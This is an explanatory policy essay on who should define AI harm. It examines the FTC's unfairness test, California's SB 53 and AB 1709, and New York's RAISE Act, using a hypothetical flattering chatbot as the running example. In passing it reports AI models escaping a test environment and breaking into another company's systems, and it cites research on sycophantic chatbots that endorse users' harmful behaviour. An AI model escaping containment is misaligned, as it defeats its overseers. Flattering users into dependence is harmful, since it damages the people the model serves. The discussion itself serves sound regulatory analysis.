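# Who Should Define AI Harm: A State Official, the Legislature, the Developer or the Courts

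## What it means to define an AI harm

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI), like the policies that AI companies write for themselves, contain an instruction to prevent harm. A *harm definition* is the part of a law or policy that specifies which AI behaviours or outcomes a company must prevent. There are four main candidates for writing it. The first is an executive official or agency. In the United States, this could be a state attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer and is elected in most states, or a federal agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The second is the legislature, which can write the definition into a statute. The third is the developer, the company that builds the AI model, which can put a definition in its own policies. The fourth is the courts, which can develop a definition case by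 case.

The term "AI harm" covers many different problems. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, sorts the harms behind such bills into six kinds: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic loss from automation, security threats and psychological harm. These kinds overlap. A shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade customers' privacy to get the data, cost some of them money and, if the higher prices track race or religion, discriminate.

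### Four questions inside a harm definition

A company cannot act on an instruction to "prevent harm" until someone has decided which kinds of outcomes count, how severe they must be, what evidence proves them, and who may change the list of harms.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew up a fairly standard starting list of harmful outcomes after reviewing more than 30 legal and technical frameworks. The list, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), includes injury to physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper also separates an AI *incident*, which has led to harm, from an AI *hazard*, which plausibly could. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, a law that covers only incidents would not apply until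 someone made it. The European Union's AI Act is close to such a law, because its duty to report serious incidents mostly applies only after harm has happened. Governments, by contrast, must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) draw that comparison in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, after running ten AI incidents through a set of reporting criteria they designed.

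The OECD paper leaves each jurisdiction to decide what makes an incident "serious", and their definitions differ widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "serious harm to a person's health" without a number. Gomez and colleagues find fault with both, because the Californian thresholds leave out, for example, a security breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people, and the European phrase gives a developer nothing to measure. They prefer the approach of EU rules on computer failures at financial firms, which set several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, an outage of more than 24 hours and a loss above €100,000.

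A definition of AI harm sets what must be proved, which can decide a case before anyone looks at the facts. It may require a confirmed injury to a named person, a risk that a sensible company would have foreseen, or a measurable rise in some problem across a population. It also affects whether harms are counted individually or together. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might rank as a moderate harm on its own, and SB 53, which counts damage from "a single incident", has no provision for adding them up.

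Defining a harm also includes the power to change the list. Legislators must pass another statute to change a list set by statute, while a developer can tighten or loosen its own policy in an afternoon. The *lag* is the time between the appearance of a new harmful behaviour and its inclusion in the definition. Much of the disagreement over the four deciders is about how much lag people will accept in exchange for a more accountable decider.

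Defining a harm is a separate job from detecting it, enforcing against it and compensating the victims. In road traffic, legislators set the speed limit, a police officer with a radar gun detects the speeding, a prosecutor seeks the fine, and the injured pedestrian sues for medical bills. AI harms need the same four jobs, and the best candidate for one may be a poor candidate for another. Developers hold most of the data that would reveal a problem early but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report it. This matters for deciding who should detect harms, but it doesn't settle who should define them. A good definition also achieves little on its own. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to ask whether anyone can observe compliance and whether some agency has the authority, expertise and budget to pursue violators. They add that the certainty of a penalty deters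 far more than its size.

### Rules, standards and delegation

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. With a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide in advance what conduct is forbidden. With a *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court or official decides case by case, after someone has acted, whether the conduct was forbidden.

The classic economic treatment is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules usually cost more to create, because someone must study the problem and choose the line. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone they govern has to guess what they require, and a judge then has to work it out again for each dispute. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens constantly, while standards suit conduct that is rare or hard to foresee. Kaplow also warns against confusing rules with simple laws. A law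 with forty pages of exceptions is still a rule if its content is set before people act.

A rule for AI might forbid chatbots to message a teenager unprompted after ten at night. Any engineer can comply with it and any auditor can check it, but it doesn't cover the same message sent at nine. A standard might forbid chatbots to exploit a child's emotional vulnerability. That would cover tactics nobody has invented yet, but a developer acting in good faith may learn only from a court judgment that it broke the law. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set a standard by requiring developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination.

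Legislators can let someone else fill in or change part of a law, including its definition of harm. This is called *delegation*. California's AB 1709, a 2026 law on minors and social media, names two addictive features and lets the attorney general add others. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, gives regulatory power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

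An official who holds such a power normally uses it through *rulemaking*. The official publishes a draft regulation, invites public comments, considers them, and issues a final version with reasons. The regulation then binds companies much as a statute would. Despite its name, rulemaking can produce either rules or standards. A company that objects can ask a court to strike the regulation down, usually by arguing that the official exceeded the power the legislature granted, skipped a step or gave poor reasons. The whole process takes at least months and often years. An official who wants to act sooner can instead sue a company under an existing standard, but a judge then ultimately decides what the standard means.

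Delegation to officials is familiar, but legislatures also delegate to courts and developers. If a statute uses a word like "unreasonable", the courts decide what it means. Legislatures leave part of the definition to a developer when they require it to publish a *safety framework*, a document stating which severe risks the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish one.

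### A chatbot that flatters

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company builds a chatbot and offers it to the public, making it both the developer and the *operator*, the company that puts a model in front of users. The chatbot's replies flatter users, which keeps teenagers talking to it.

One million teenagers use the feature. For most of them the flattery is harmless or pleasant, but 5,000, or one in 200, suffer harm valued at $2,000 each, for a total of $10 million: lost sleep, falling grades, friends they no longer see. Removing the feature would cost users $6 million in lost benefit and prevent 80% of the harm, or $8 million.

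On those figures, removal has a net benefit of $2 million. That would fall to zero if the harm to each teenager were $1,500 instead of $2,000, because removal would then prevent only $6 million of harm. So the answer depends heavily on the dollar value someone assigns to a term of bad sleep and lost friendships, which has no market price. A threshold like SB 53's would not help either, since nobody has died and none of the $10 million is property damage.

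Each decider would reach the case by a different road:

- An attorney general would probably hear of it from parents, demand the company's records, and either sue under existing consumer law or, with the right delegation, propose a regulation against the feature. The FTC could apply its unfairness test, which weighs injury to consumers against benefits.
- The legislature would hold hearings and pass a statute that names the behaviour, as California did in SB 1119, its 2026 law on companion chatbots and children.
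- The developer would notice the long sessions in its own data, perhaps before anyone outside knew of them, and decide whether its policies allow a feature that also keeps users coming back.
- A court would wait for a family to sue. A judge or jury would then decide whether the design was unreasonably dangerous and whether it harmed that particular child.

### Why some harms are easier to define than others

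Mass-casualty misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, is among the easiest AI harms to define, because nobody disputes that deaths are harm and investigators can count them. Legislators still have to choose a threshold, and they have been willing to change it. An earlier California Assembly analysis of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, but it was 50 by the time the bill became law. New York's RAISE Act set it at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage as of December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and amendments the following March brought some of the act's key definitions into line with California's. There is no particular reason to prefer 50 to 100, but either threshold covers the disasters people have in mind. The wording around the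 threshold is harder to apply. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the deaths, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and someone will have to interpret those standards later.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is much harder to define as a harm. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that heavy use and addiction can be mistaken for each other. A teenager's unhappiness has many other possible causes, and some users get real comfort or help from the same conversations. Suitable measures are also lacking. When Gomez and colleagues scored a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users on a five-level severity scale, it reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4, "severe", although regulators had plainly treated it as severe. The scale had no descriptors for distress or dependence, and no way to add up moderate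 scores across categories. Ten incidents scored by one team are a small sample, but scoring more would not help the scale rank dependence without a descriptor for it.

The companies' own figures do not show which product is safer. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions. The two companies measured overlapping but different things, and OpenAI counted people while Anthropic counted interactions.

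Discrimination is hard to define for another reason. American law has forbidden it in lending, hiring and housing for decades, so there is little argument over whether it is a harm. But testing a model for it requires a definition of fairness, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which are incompatible with one another.

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. It has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would default, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who would default and wrongly flags 20% of those who would repay. It therefore makes 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones in group A, so 80% of its flags are right. In group B it makes 16 correct flags and 16 wrong ones, so only half are right. The model is fair if the test is equal error rates, but it treats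 group B badly if the test is that flags should be equally reliable for both groups. As long as the groups default at different rates, a model that catches some defaulters and also wrongly flags some people who would repay cannot pass both tests. Better data might reduce the wrong flags, but someone has to choose which test to use as long as any remain.

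## The FTC's unfairness test

Congress has largely left one definition of harm to an agency for more than a century. When it created the FTC in 1914, it told the agency to stop "unfair methods of competition" without listing them. The Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co* (1972) quotes the Senate committee's reason, which came from a manufacturers' representative: if Congress wrote twenty unfair practices into the law, businesses could invent others. A House report agreed that listing them would be "an endless task". Congress chose a standard over a rule so that the law would not lag behind new practices.

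### From competitors to consumers

The standard at first protected businesses more than their customers. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that the FTC had to show harm to competitors. The Court took a broader view three years later. Keppel & Brothers sold penny candy in packs that sometimes held a prize, which tempted children to gamble, and the Court let the FTC stop the scheme because it exploited children "unable to protect themselves". In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so the FTC could protect consumers whether or not any competitor suffered.

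The FTC first said what made a practice unfair, as opposed to deceptive, in 1964. On January 11 of that year the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the FTC proposed to require health warnings on cigarette packs and advertisements, and by July it had a final rule. To justify the rule it named three factors: whether a practice offends established public policy, whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers or businesses.

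The FTC had moved from evidence to a binding definition of harm in six months, but its rule never took effect. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz describe in *Three Rules and a Constitution* how Congress first had the rule postponed and then replaced it with a statute. The FTC had wanted cigarette packs to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress required only the words "may be hazardous to your health" and barred the FTC from requiring anything more on the pack.

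The three factors stayed in use after the rule ended. Sperry & Hutchinson sold trading stamps, which shoppers collected and redeemed for gifts, and it sued businesses that let people swap them. The FTC called these lawsuits unfair but lost in the Supreme Court, because it had not based its order on harm to consumers or on the unfairness of the practice itself. But the Court wrote that the FTC could consider "public values" beyond antitrust law, and quoted the 1964 factors with apparent approval. It did not explain how to weigh them, and the FTC concluded that any one of them might be enough.

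### The children's advertising rule and the retreat

In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that commercials are meant to sell them something. Westen, in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, recalls being put in charge of the proceeding. The FTC was also considering banning advertisements for the sugary products most likely to rot children's teeth from programmes aimed at under-12s. Mnookin and Foote (1980) observed that it relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents to limit it, rather than on the better-established law of deception. They quote the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who put legal theory aside and spoke of a "conviction" that advertising to children was "inherently unfair".

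The reaction nearly destroyed the agency's power. *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981) quotes a newspaper editorial that accepted that children should eat less sugar but said the plan would make the FTC "a great national nanny". Congress withheld the agency's funding, which closed it for several days, and barred it from using unfairness as a basis for rules on children's advertising. The FTC dropped the proposal in 1981. According to MacLeod and colleagues, it could not show that a ban would achieve its purpose, or that it could block the offending advertisements without suppressing many useful ones.

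J. Howard Beales, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau in the early 2000s, blames the open-ended use of "public policy" and morality. He argues that commissioners could condemn a practice based on their own values without showing that it hurt anyone. Beales served under a Republican chairman who wanted a narrower test, so he is not neutral, but another proposal from the same period as the sugar proposal supports him. It would have made advertisers of non-prescription medicines use only the exact words that another agency required on the label, and the FTC's record contained no analysis of whether other wording harmed buyers. His explanation fits the sugar proposal less well. Tooth decay is a tangible injury, and that proposal failed mostly because the ban was too blunt.

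In December 1980 all five commissioners signed a letter to two senators that narrowed the test. That letter, the FTC's policy statement (1980), made "unjustified consumer injury" the main concern, set three conditions for it, and dropped immorality as a separate ground. It treated public policy mostly as evidence of injury, though a very clear policy could sometimes decide a case alone. The FTC gave up that exception in a 1982 letter, and in 1994 Congress wrote the narrower test into law.

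Section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018) now bars the FTC from calling a practice unfair unless it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC may treat established public policies as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision. If ten states passed laws against chatbots that form emotional bonds with children, for example, the FTC could cite those laws as evidence that such bonds do harm, but it would still have to prove the injury.

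### What satisfies each part

Most *substantial injuries* involve money, and the FTC can prove them with bills, refund records and complaints. Risks to health and safety also count. A small loss can be substantial if enough people suffer it. In 1980 the pest-control company Orkin broke 207,000 fixed-price contracts by raising its annual fee. The average customer lost about $7 a year, but Orkin took in more than $7.5 million, and the FTC found the injury substantial. The risk of a rare accident can also qualify if the accident is severe enough. International Harvester did not warn farmers that its tractors could spurt fuel and explode. Fewer than 0.001% of the tractors had such an accident, yet the FTC held that the danger met the test.

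Emotional harm is the difficult category because, according to the 1980 statement, "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The commissioners were thinking of viewers who found an advertisement tasteless. In a footnote, they allowed that emotional harm might count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, which they compared to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

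The FTC can show that an injury was one consumers *could not reasonably avoid* by proving that the seller interfered with their choice. Some sellers hide facts. Others use coercion, like the furnace salesmen who took a customer's furnace apart and refused to reassemble it until the customer bought parts or services. The 1980 statement also mentions undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers, such as cancer patients offered fake cures. Under the statement, buyers are not expected to hire experts to test every product, even though they could in theory. Beales stresses that the test also limits the FTC. Fast food and fast cars do a lot of harm, but people know roughly what they are choosing, and Beales thinks only Congress should overrule them.

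To *weigh the benefits*, the FTC looks at what consumers gain from the practice, such as lower prices or convenience, and at what a remedy would cost them and everyone else. A warning on a tractor cost International Harvester almost nothing. By contrast, in 1984 the FTC declined to ban loan contracts that made defaulting borrowers pay the lender's legal fees. It reasoned that lenders already had an incentive to keep those fees down, and that a ban might encourage borrowers to raise more defences, which would increase legal costs overall. Beales admits that harms and benefits often come in different units, such as injuries and dollars, but he would rather the FTC compare them openly than avoid the comparison.

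### The flattering chatbot under the test

In the flattering chatbot hypothetical, removing the feature would prevent $8 million of harm and cost users $6 million in benefits. The rate of injury, one in 200, is more than 500 times that of the exploding tractors, and the total injury of $10 million is larger than Orkin's $7.5 million. The FTC would seem to have a case on those figures. But each part of the test requires someone to make a debatable choice, and any one of those choices can reverse the answer.

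The FTC would first have to decide how much of the $2,000 in harm to each of the 5,000 affected teenagers is the kind of injury its test covers. Lost sleep is plausibly a harm to health. Falling grades might be too, if the FTC can link them to the lost sleep. Lost friendships look like the emotional harm that the 1980 statement ordinarily excludes, although they may be the worst of the three for a 14-year-old. The FTC would also need evidence that the flattery caused the harm, such as a comparison with similar teenagers who used the chatbot without it.

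The company would then argue that a teenager can close the app and that parents can delete it. The FTC could reply that the users are children, as in the candy case, and that a girl who enjoys the chatbot cannot tell that she will be the one in 200. If the company could identify her from its data but she did not know she was at risk, her position would resemble the farmers'. This reply is stronger for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old, and weaker if the app has a clear switch that turns off the flattery.

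The benefits are just as disputable. Users like being flattered, and an economist would normally count that enjoyment as a benefit. The FTC might argue that part of it is only relief from a craving that the product created. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC can also weigh any cost to the company of rebuilding and retesting its model to comply.

This table changes one choice at a time and leaves the other figures alone:

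| Choice | Harm prevented | Cost of removal | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $8.0 million | $6.0 million | +$2.0 million |
| Exclude $600 of each $2,000 as purely emotional | $5.6 million | $6.0 million | −$0.4 million |
| Treat 2,000 of the 5,000 teenagers as able to avoid the harm | $4.8 million | $6.0 million | −$1.2 million |
| Count only half of users' pleasure as a benefit | $8.0 million | $3.0 million | +$5.0 million |
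| Add $2.5 million in compliance costs | $8.0 million | $8.5 million | −$0.5 million |

Beales would probably tell the FTC not to intervene, because he thinks it should not second-guess the market when costs and benefits are closely balanced or when people dispute that there is an injury at all. Both are true here. The FTC could improve its case by demanding less. Suppose it required only that the chatbot stop flattering users after an hour's conversation. If this prevented $6 million of harm at a cost of $1 million, the net benefit would rise to $5 million, and most teenagers would hardly notice the change.

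### Definition by lawsuit

The FTC can define unfair practices in advance through rulemaking, but it has mostly defined them by suing one company at a time. The best example is data security, where no general rule specified how well American companies had to protect their customers' data. From 2005 the FTC brought cases against companies with poor security, and nearly all of them settled. Two companies contested their cases, and the courts' rulings set much of the current law on the limits of this approach.

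Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They obtained card details from more than 619,000 customers and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and had no firewall at critical points. At one hotel, the user name and the password were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it which precautions the law required. The US Constitution requires the government to give people fair notice of what is forbidden before it punishes them.

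In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected that argument. It read the three-part test as a cost-benefit analysis, in which a company must compare the probability and size of the harms that consumers cannot reasonably avoid with the cost to consumers of better security. This test is vague, but the court held that a business regulated by a civil statute is not entitled to a rule that removes "all close calls". It is enough that the company could reasonably foresee a court finding against it. The FTC had published a guide to data security in 2007 and had filed complaints against other companies with similar failings. The court also thought the danger should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second break-in.

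The narrow ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether Wyndham's security was unfair. Because Wyndham had insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference, the court asked only whether the statute itself gave notice, which is an easier test for the government to pass. The judges also showed some sympathy for Wyndham, finding the FTC's earlier settlements of little use as a guide to the law. When they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to study its complaints, the agency's lawyer could not give an example.

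LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had more success. The file-sharing program LimeWire, which was on a billing manager's computer against company policy, exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security firm downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, when LabMD refused, arranged for the FTC to get a copy. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because the agency had not proved substantial injury. The commissioners overruled the judge, holding that the exposure was itself a harm to privacy, and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme that the FTC could police for at least 20 years.

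The Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but objected that the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. In passages quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group, the court wrote that the order "contains no prohibitions" and imposes "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A company could owe $41,484 for each violation or each day of one, and no judge could say with confidence what counted as a violation. The court suggested that it might have upheld an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs.

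So the FTC can sue under a vague standard, at least in the Third Circuit, but in the Eleventh Circuit its orders must be fairly precise. It could order the flattering chatbot's developer to turn off a named feature for anyone under 18, but not to make the product "reasonably safe for teenagers".

The Eleventh Circuit also held that a practice is unfair only if it breaks an established legal standard in a statute, the Constitution or judge-made law, however much injury it causes. This condition could matter more for new kinds of AI harm. It seems to conflict with the 1980 statement, under which injury "by itself" can be sufficient, and with the limit that Congress placed on public policy in 1994. The Third Circuit accepted that the test might have a requirement beyond the three parts but did not identify one. Under the Eleventh Circuit's reading, the FTC could treat emotional manipulation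 by a chatbot as unfair only if it found an older legal wrong that resembles it. The condition may not be very demanding, since in LabMD's case the court itself supplied the legal standard, the law of negligence.

Settlements also limit the method. Once the FTC wins a contested order, it can seek penalties from any other company that knowingly does the same thing, but the statute doesn't extend this power to orders that a company agreed to. Since most companies settle, the FTC can spend years building a definition that other companies study closely but that formally binds only the companies that signed settlements.

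### Discriminatory AI

In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, Selbst and Barocas (2023) make the most ambitious proposal to apply the test to AI. They argue that the FTC can act against discriminatory AI without a new law, and can reach industries, companies, harms and practices that discrimination law does not. The unfairness test covers most of commerce, not only jobs, housing and credit. It could apply to a voice assistant that fails to understand some accents, or to the company that sells a biased hiring tool as well as the employer that uses it. They suggest that the FTC model its enforcement on the data-security cases by suing companies that skip reasonable precautions.

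The three parts of the test fit some cases well. A person whom a model wrongly turns down for a flat suffers a real loss, and she can hardly avoid a system she does not know exists. But the test compares total injuries with total benefits across all consumers, regardless of how they are distributed. If the bank's model wrongly flags 10 good borrowers in group A and 16 in group B, the FTC would weigh 26 refused loans against the benefits of fewer defaults. The total would be the same if all 26 borrowers were in group B. To object to the unequal split, the FTC would have to count unequal treatment as an injury in itself or rely on the public policy against discrimination, which Congress allows only as supporting evidence.

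Selbst and Barocas also address two legal objections. One is that unfairness does not include discrimination, because Congress dealt with discrimination in separate statutes that specify who is protected and what defences a company has. The other is the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. In September 2023, a federal court in Texas accepted arguments of this kind and ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which applies a nearly identical unfairness test to financial companies, could not treat discrimination as unfair. That ruling does not bind the FTC, which can point to Congress's refusal in 1914 to limit "unfair" to known wrongs, but any company the FTC sued on this theory would cite the ruling. The data-security model also has a weakness after LabMD, because an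 order to take "reasonable" steps against bias would invite the same challenge.

### The FTC's AI cases

The FTC's best-known unfairness case about AI is its December 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees acted on them by following customers, searching them (including an 11-year-old girl), ordering them to leave or calling the police. The FTC alleged that false matches were more common in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. As in its data-security complaints, it listed the precautions that Rite Aid had not taken, such as testing the system's accuracy, rejecting blurry photographs and training staff.

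Rite Aid agreed to an order barring it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, which is far more specific than the order LabMD received. The case also suggests how the FTC can include emotional harm in an unfairness claim, since it alleged humiliation together with searches and expulsions, which are tangible. But Rite Aid settled, so no judge ruled on whether the FTC had applied the test correctly.

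In a July 2024 case closer to that of the flattering chatbot, the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney sued NGL Labs, whose app let teenagers receive anonymous messages. They alleged that NGL unfairly marketed the app to minors while knowing about the bullying on it, and that it misled users about its AI filter for abusive messages. NGL paid $5 million and agreed to keep out users under 18. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who later became chairman, supported the case because of what NGL knew and did, but wrote that the law did not always forbid marketing anonymous messaging apps to teenagers.

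Most of the FTC's AI cases in 2024 and 2025 alleged deception rather than unfairness. It sued DoNotPay over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer", and Workado over the advertised accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Beales's account of the two theories explains this preference. The FTC can skip the cost-benefit analysis in a deception case because a false claim rarely has any benefits to weigh. If the flattering chatbot's maker had advertised it as "safe for teens", the FTC would probably start with that claim. The FTC has also reversed itself on unfairness. It withdrew a 2024 order against the AI writing tool Rytr, then in 2026 proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy.

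The FTC has so far been collecting evidence on companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children. Their answers could supply the figures assumed in the hypothetical case.

### State versions of the test

Every state has its own consumer protection statute, and lawyers call many of them "little FTC acts" because legislators copied the federal wording. These statutes are often stronger than the federal law. Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on unfair practices, while most state laws let both the attorney general and injured consumers sue. State attorneys general can also commonly seek penalties for a first violation, which the FTC can usually do only if a company has broken an order or a specific rule.

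States define "unfair" differently. Some have adopted the three-part federal test. Others, including Massachusetts and Connecticut, still use versions of the 1964 factors, which refer to immoral and unscrupulous conduct. North Carolina's courts apply similar adjectives, and Sawchak (2012) complains that judges usually cannot explain why a company's conduct does or does not fit them. He wants the state to adopt the federal requirement that the injury be one the plaintiff could not reasonably avoid. New York's main consumer statute covered only deception until the legislature added unfair and abusive practices in 2025.

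Massachusetts has gone furthest in letting an official define unfair practices. Its consumer protection law, Chapter 93A, lets the attorney general issue regulations that say which practices are unfair, as long as they are consistent with how the FTC and the federal courts interpret the FTC Act. In the 1990s the attorney general used this power to make it an unfair practice to sell handguns without certain safety features, including some meant to protect children. Gun makers objected that this was a job for the legislature, but the state's highest court upheld the attorney general's authority in 1999.

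A Massachusetts attorney general could use the same power to issue a regulation that makes it unfair to offer the flattery feature to anyone under 18, without a new statute. The office has already applied existing law to AI. In July 2025 it reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, after alleging that the company had not tested its AI lending model for discrimination.

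## The case for a state official

Supporters of having a state official define harm want an arrangement for AI like the one in Massachusetts. The legislature would set the aim and limits, and an attorney general or agency would keep the list of harms up to date.

### What an official can see and do

An official can act on a new harm without waiting for the legislature. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal think tank, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that three of the law's four categories apply only after physical harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is killed or injured. LawAI wants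 legislators to widen the definition and let the state's emergency services office add categories by regulation, since nobody can reliably predict what the next models will do. The legislature's 2026 session ended on August 31, so legislators will have to wait until at least 2027 to change the law themselves. An official with the power LawAI describes could have published a draft regulation within weeks of the break-in, although finishing one takes much longer.

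Officials can also compare companies. New York's 2026 law on chatbots and children requires the attorney general to run a website for complaints. The July 2026 version of California's SB 1119 requires chatbot companies to undergo independent audits every year and send the confidential reports to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Suppose one in 100 of the 5,000 families affected by the flattering chatbot complains. The attorney general then has 50 complaints that describe the same pattern, while each parent knows about one unhappy teenager. The office can demand records from that company and from a rival whose chatbot doesn't flatter, and compare similar teenagers on the two products, which neither a parent nor either company could easily do alone.

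An attorney general earns nothing from a narrow definition of AI harm, though elected officials have incentives of their own. The same committee analysis summarises research by Stanford computer scientists on *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users trusted such models more and wanted to keep using them. A developer that defined sycophancy as a harm would therefore give up some of its users' time and loyalty.

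The public can vote an official out, and a company can challenge a regulation in court, but a parent who thinks a developer's policy is too lax usually has nobody to appeal to. Elections are an imprecise check, though. In *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, New York's attorney general, Letitia James (2026), announced a new AI unit alongside a forced-labour lawsuit against the owners of a former hotel, the arrest of an alleged property fraudster and a ban on a landlord. New Yorkers who dislike how James defines a chatbot harm can only vote on her record as a whole.

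Critics think this leaves too much to one person. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 relied on the phrase "unreasonable risk". The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to define the phrase, and that legislators and voters would struggle to have a say as safety standards changed. This slightly overstates the power, since an attorney general suing under a vague statute still has to persuade a judge. In the final act, the Department of Financial Services writes the safety rules, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, and the attorney general's office leads enforcement.

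### California's AB 1709

California's AB 1709 governs social media, not AI, but it shows how a legislature can share the job of defining harm with an official. From January 1, 2027, a platform may not offer an "addictive feature" to anyone under 16, though it can keep those users if it turns the features off for them.

The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) reproduces, describes these as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". It then lists autoplay and an "addictive feed", which picks posts or videos for a user based on information about that user. The last item is "any other feature defined in regulations" that the attorney general adopts, which lets the attorney general add to the list without another vote in the legislature.

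The April 2026 version of the bill would have banned under-16s from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. Its definition of an addictive feature included notifications, endless scrolling and autoplay, together with their "functional equivalents". The attorney general could already extend the bill to other platforms, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709* (2026) gave the reason as "to remain evergreen". In June the bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, agreed to amendments that replaced the ban on accounts with a ban on features, cut the list to feeds and autoplay, and let the attorney general add other features to it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* (2026) sets out these amendments.

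In Kaplow's terms, legislators replaced a standard with a rule and a way to update it. Many apps have streaks, counters that reward a user for opening the app every day. A company would have had to guess whether a court would see a streak as the functional equivalent of autoplay under the April wording, but under the enacted wording, streaks are lawful until the attorney general lists them. Notifications are another obvious candidate for the list, but companies would argue that legislators had included them and chose to remove them.

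The opening description is the main limit on the attorney general's power, if courts read it as a condition on every addition. The attorney general would then need evidence that a feature exploits users psychologically, that companies intend it to maximise engagement, and that it foreseeably leads to compulsive use. A photo filter that makes girls unhappy with their faces but doesn't lead to compulsive use could not be added. The state could argue instead that legislators simply declared feeds and autoplay addictive and gave the attorney general the same power. The wording permits either reading, but the first seems better, because otherwise the description would have no effect.

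The attorney general also faces more familiar limits. The regulations must serve the purpose of protecting minors online. The attorney general can extend the law to other services only after finding that this is necessary to cover services that offer addictive features to under-16s. The April analysis predicted that the office would also use this power to exclude harmless services. Under California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, the public has 45 days to comment, and a separate state office then checks each regulation for necessity, clarity and legal authority.

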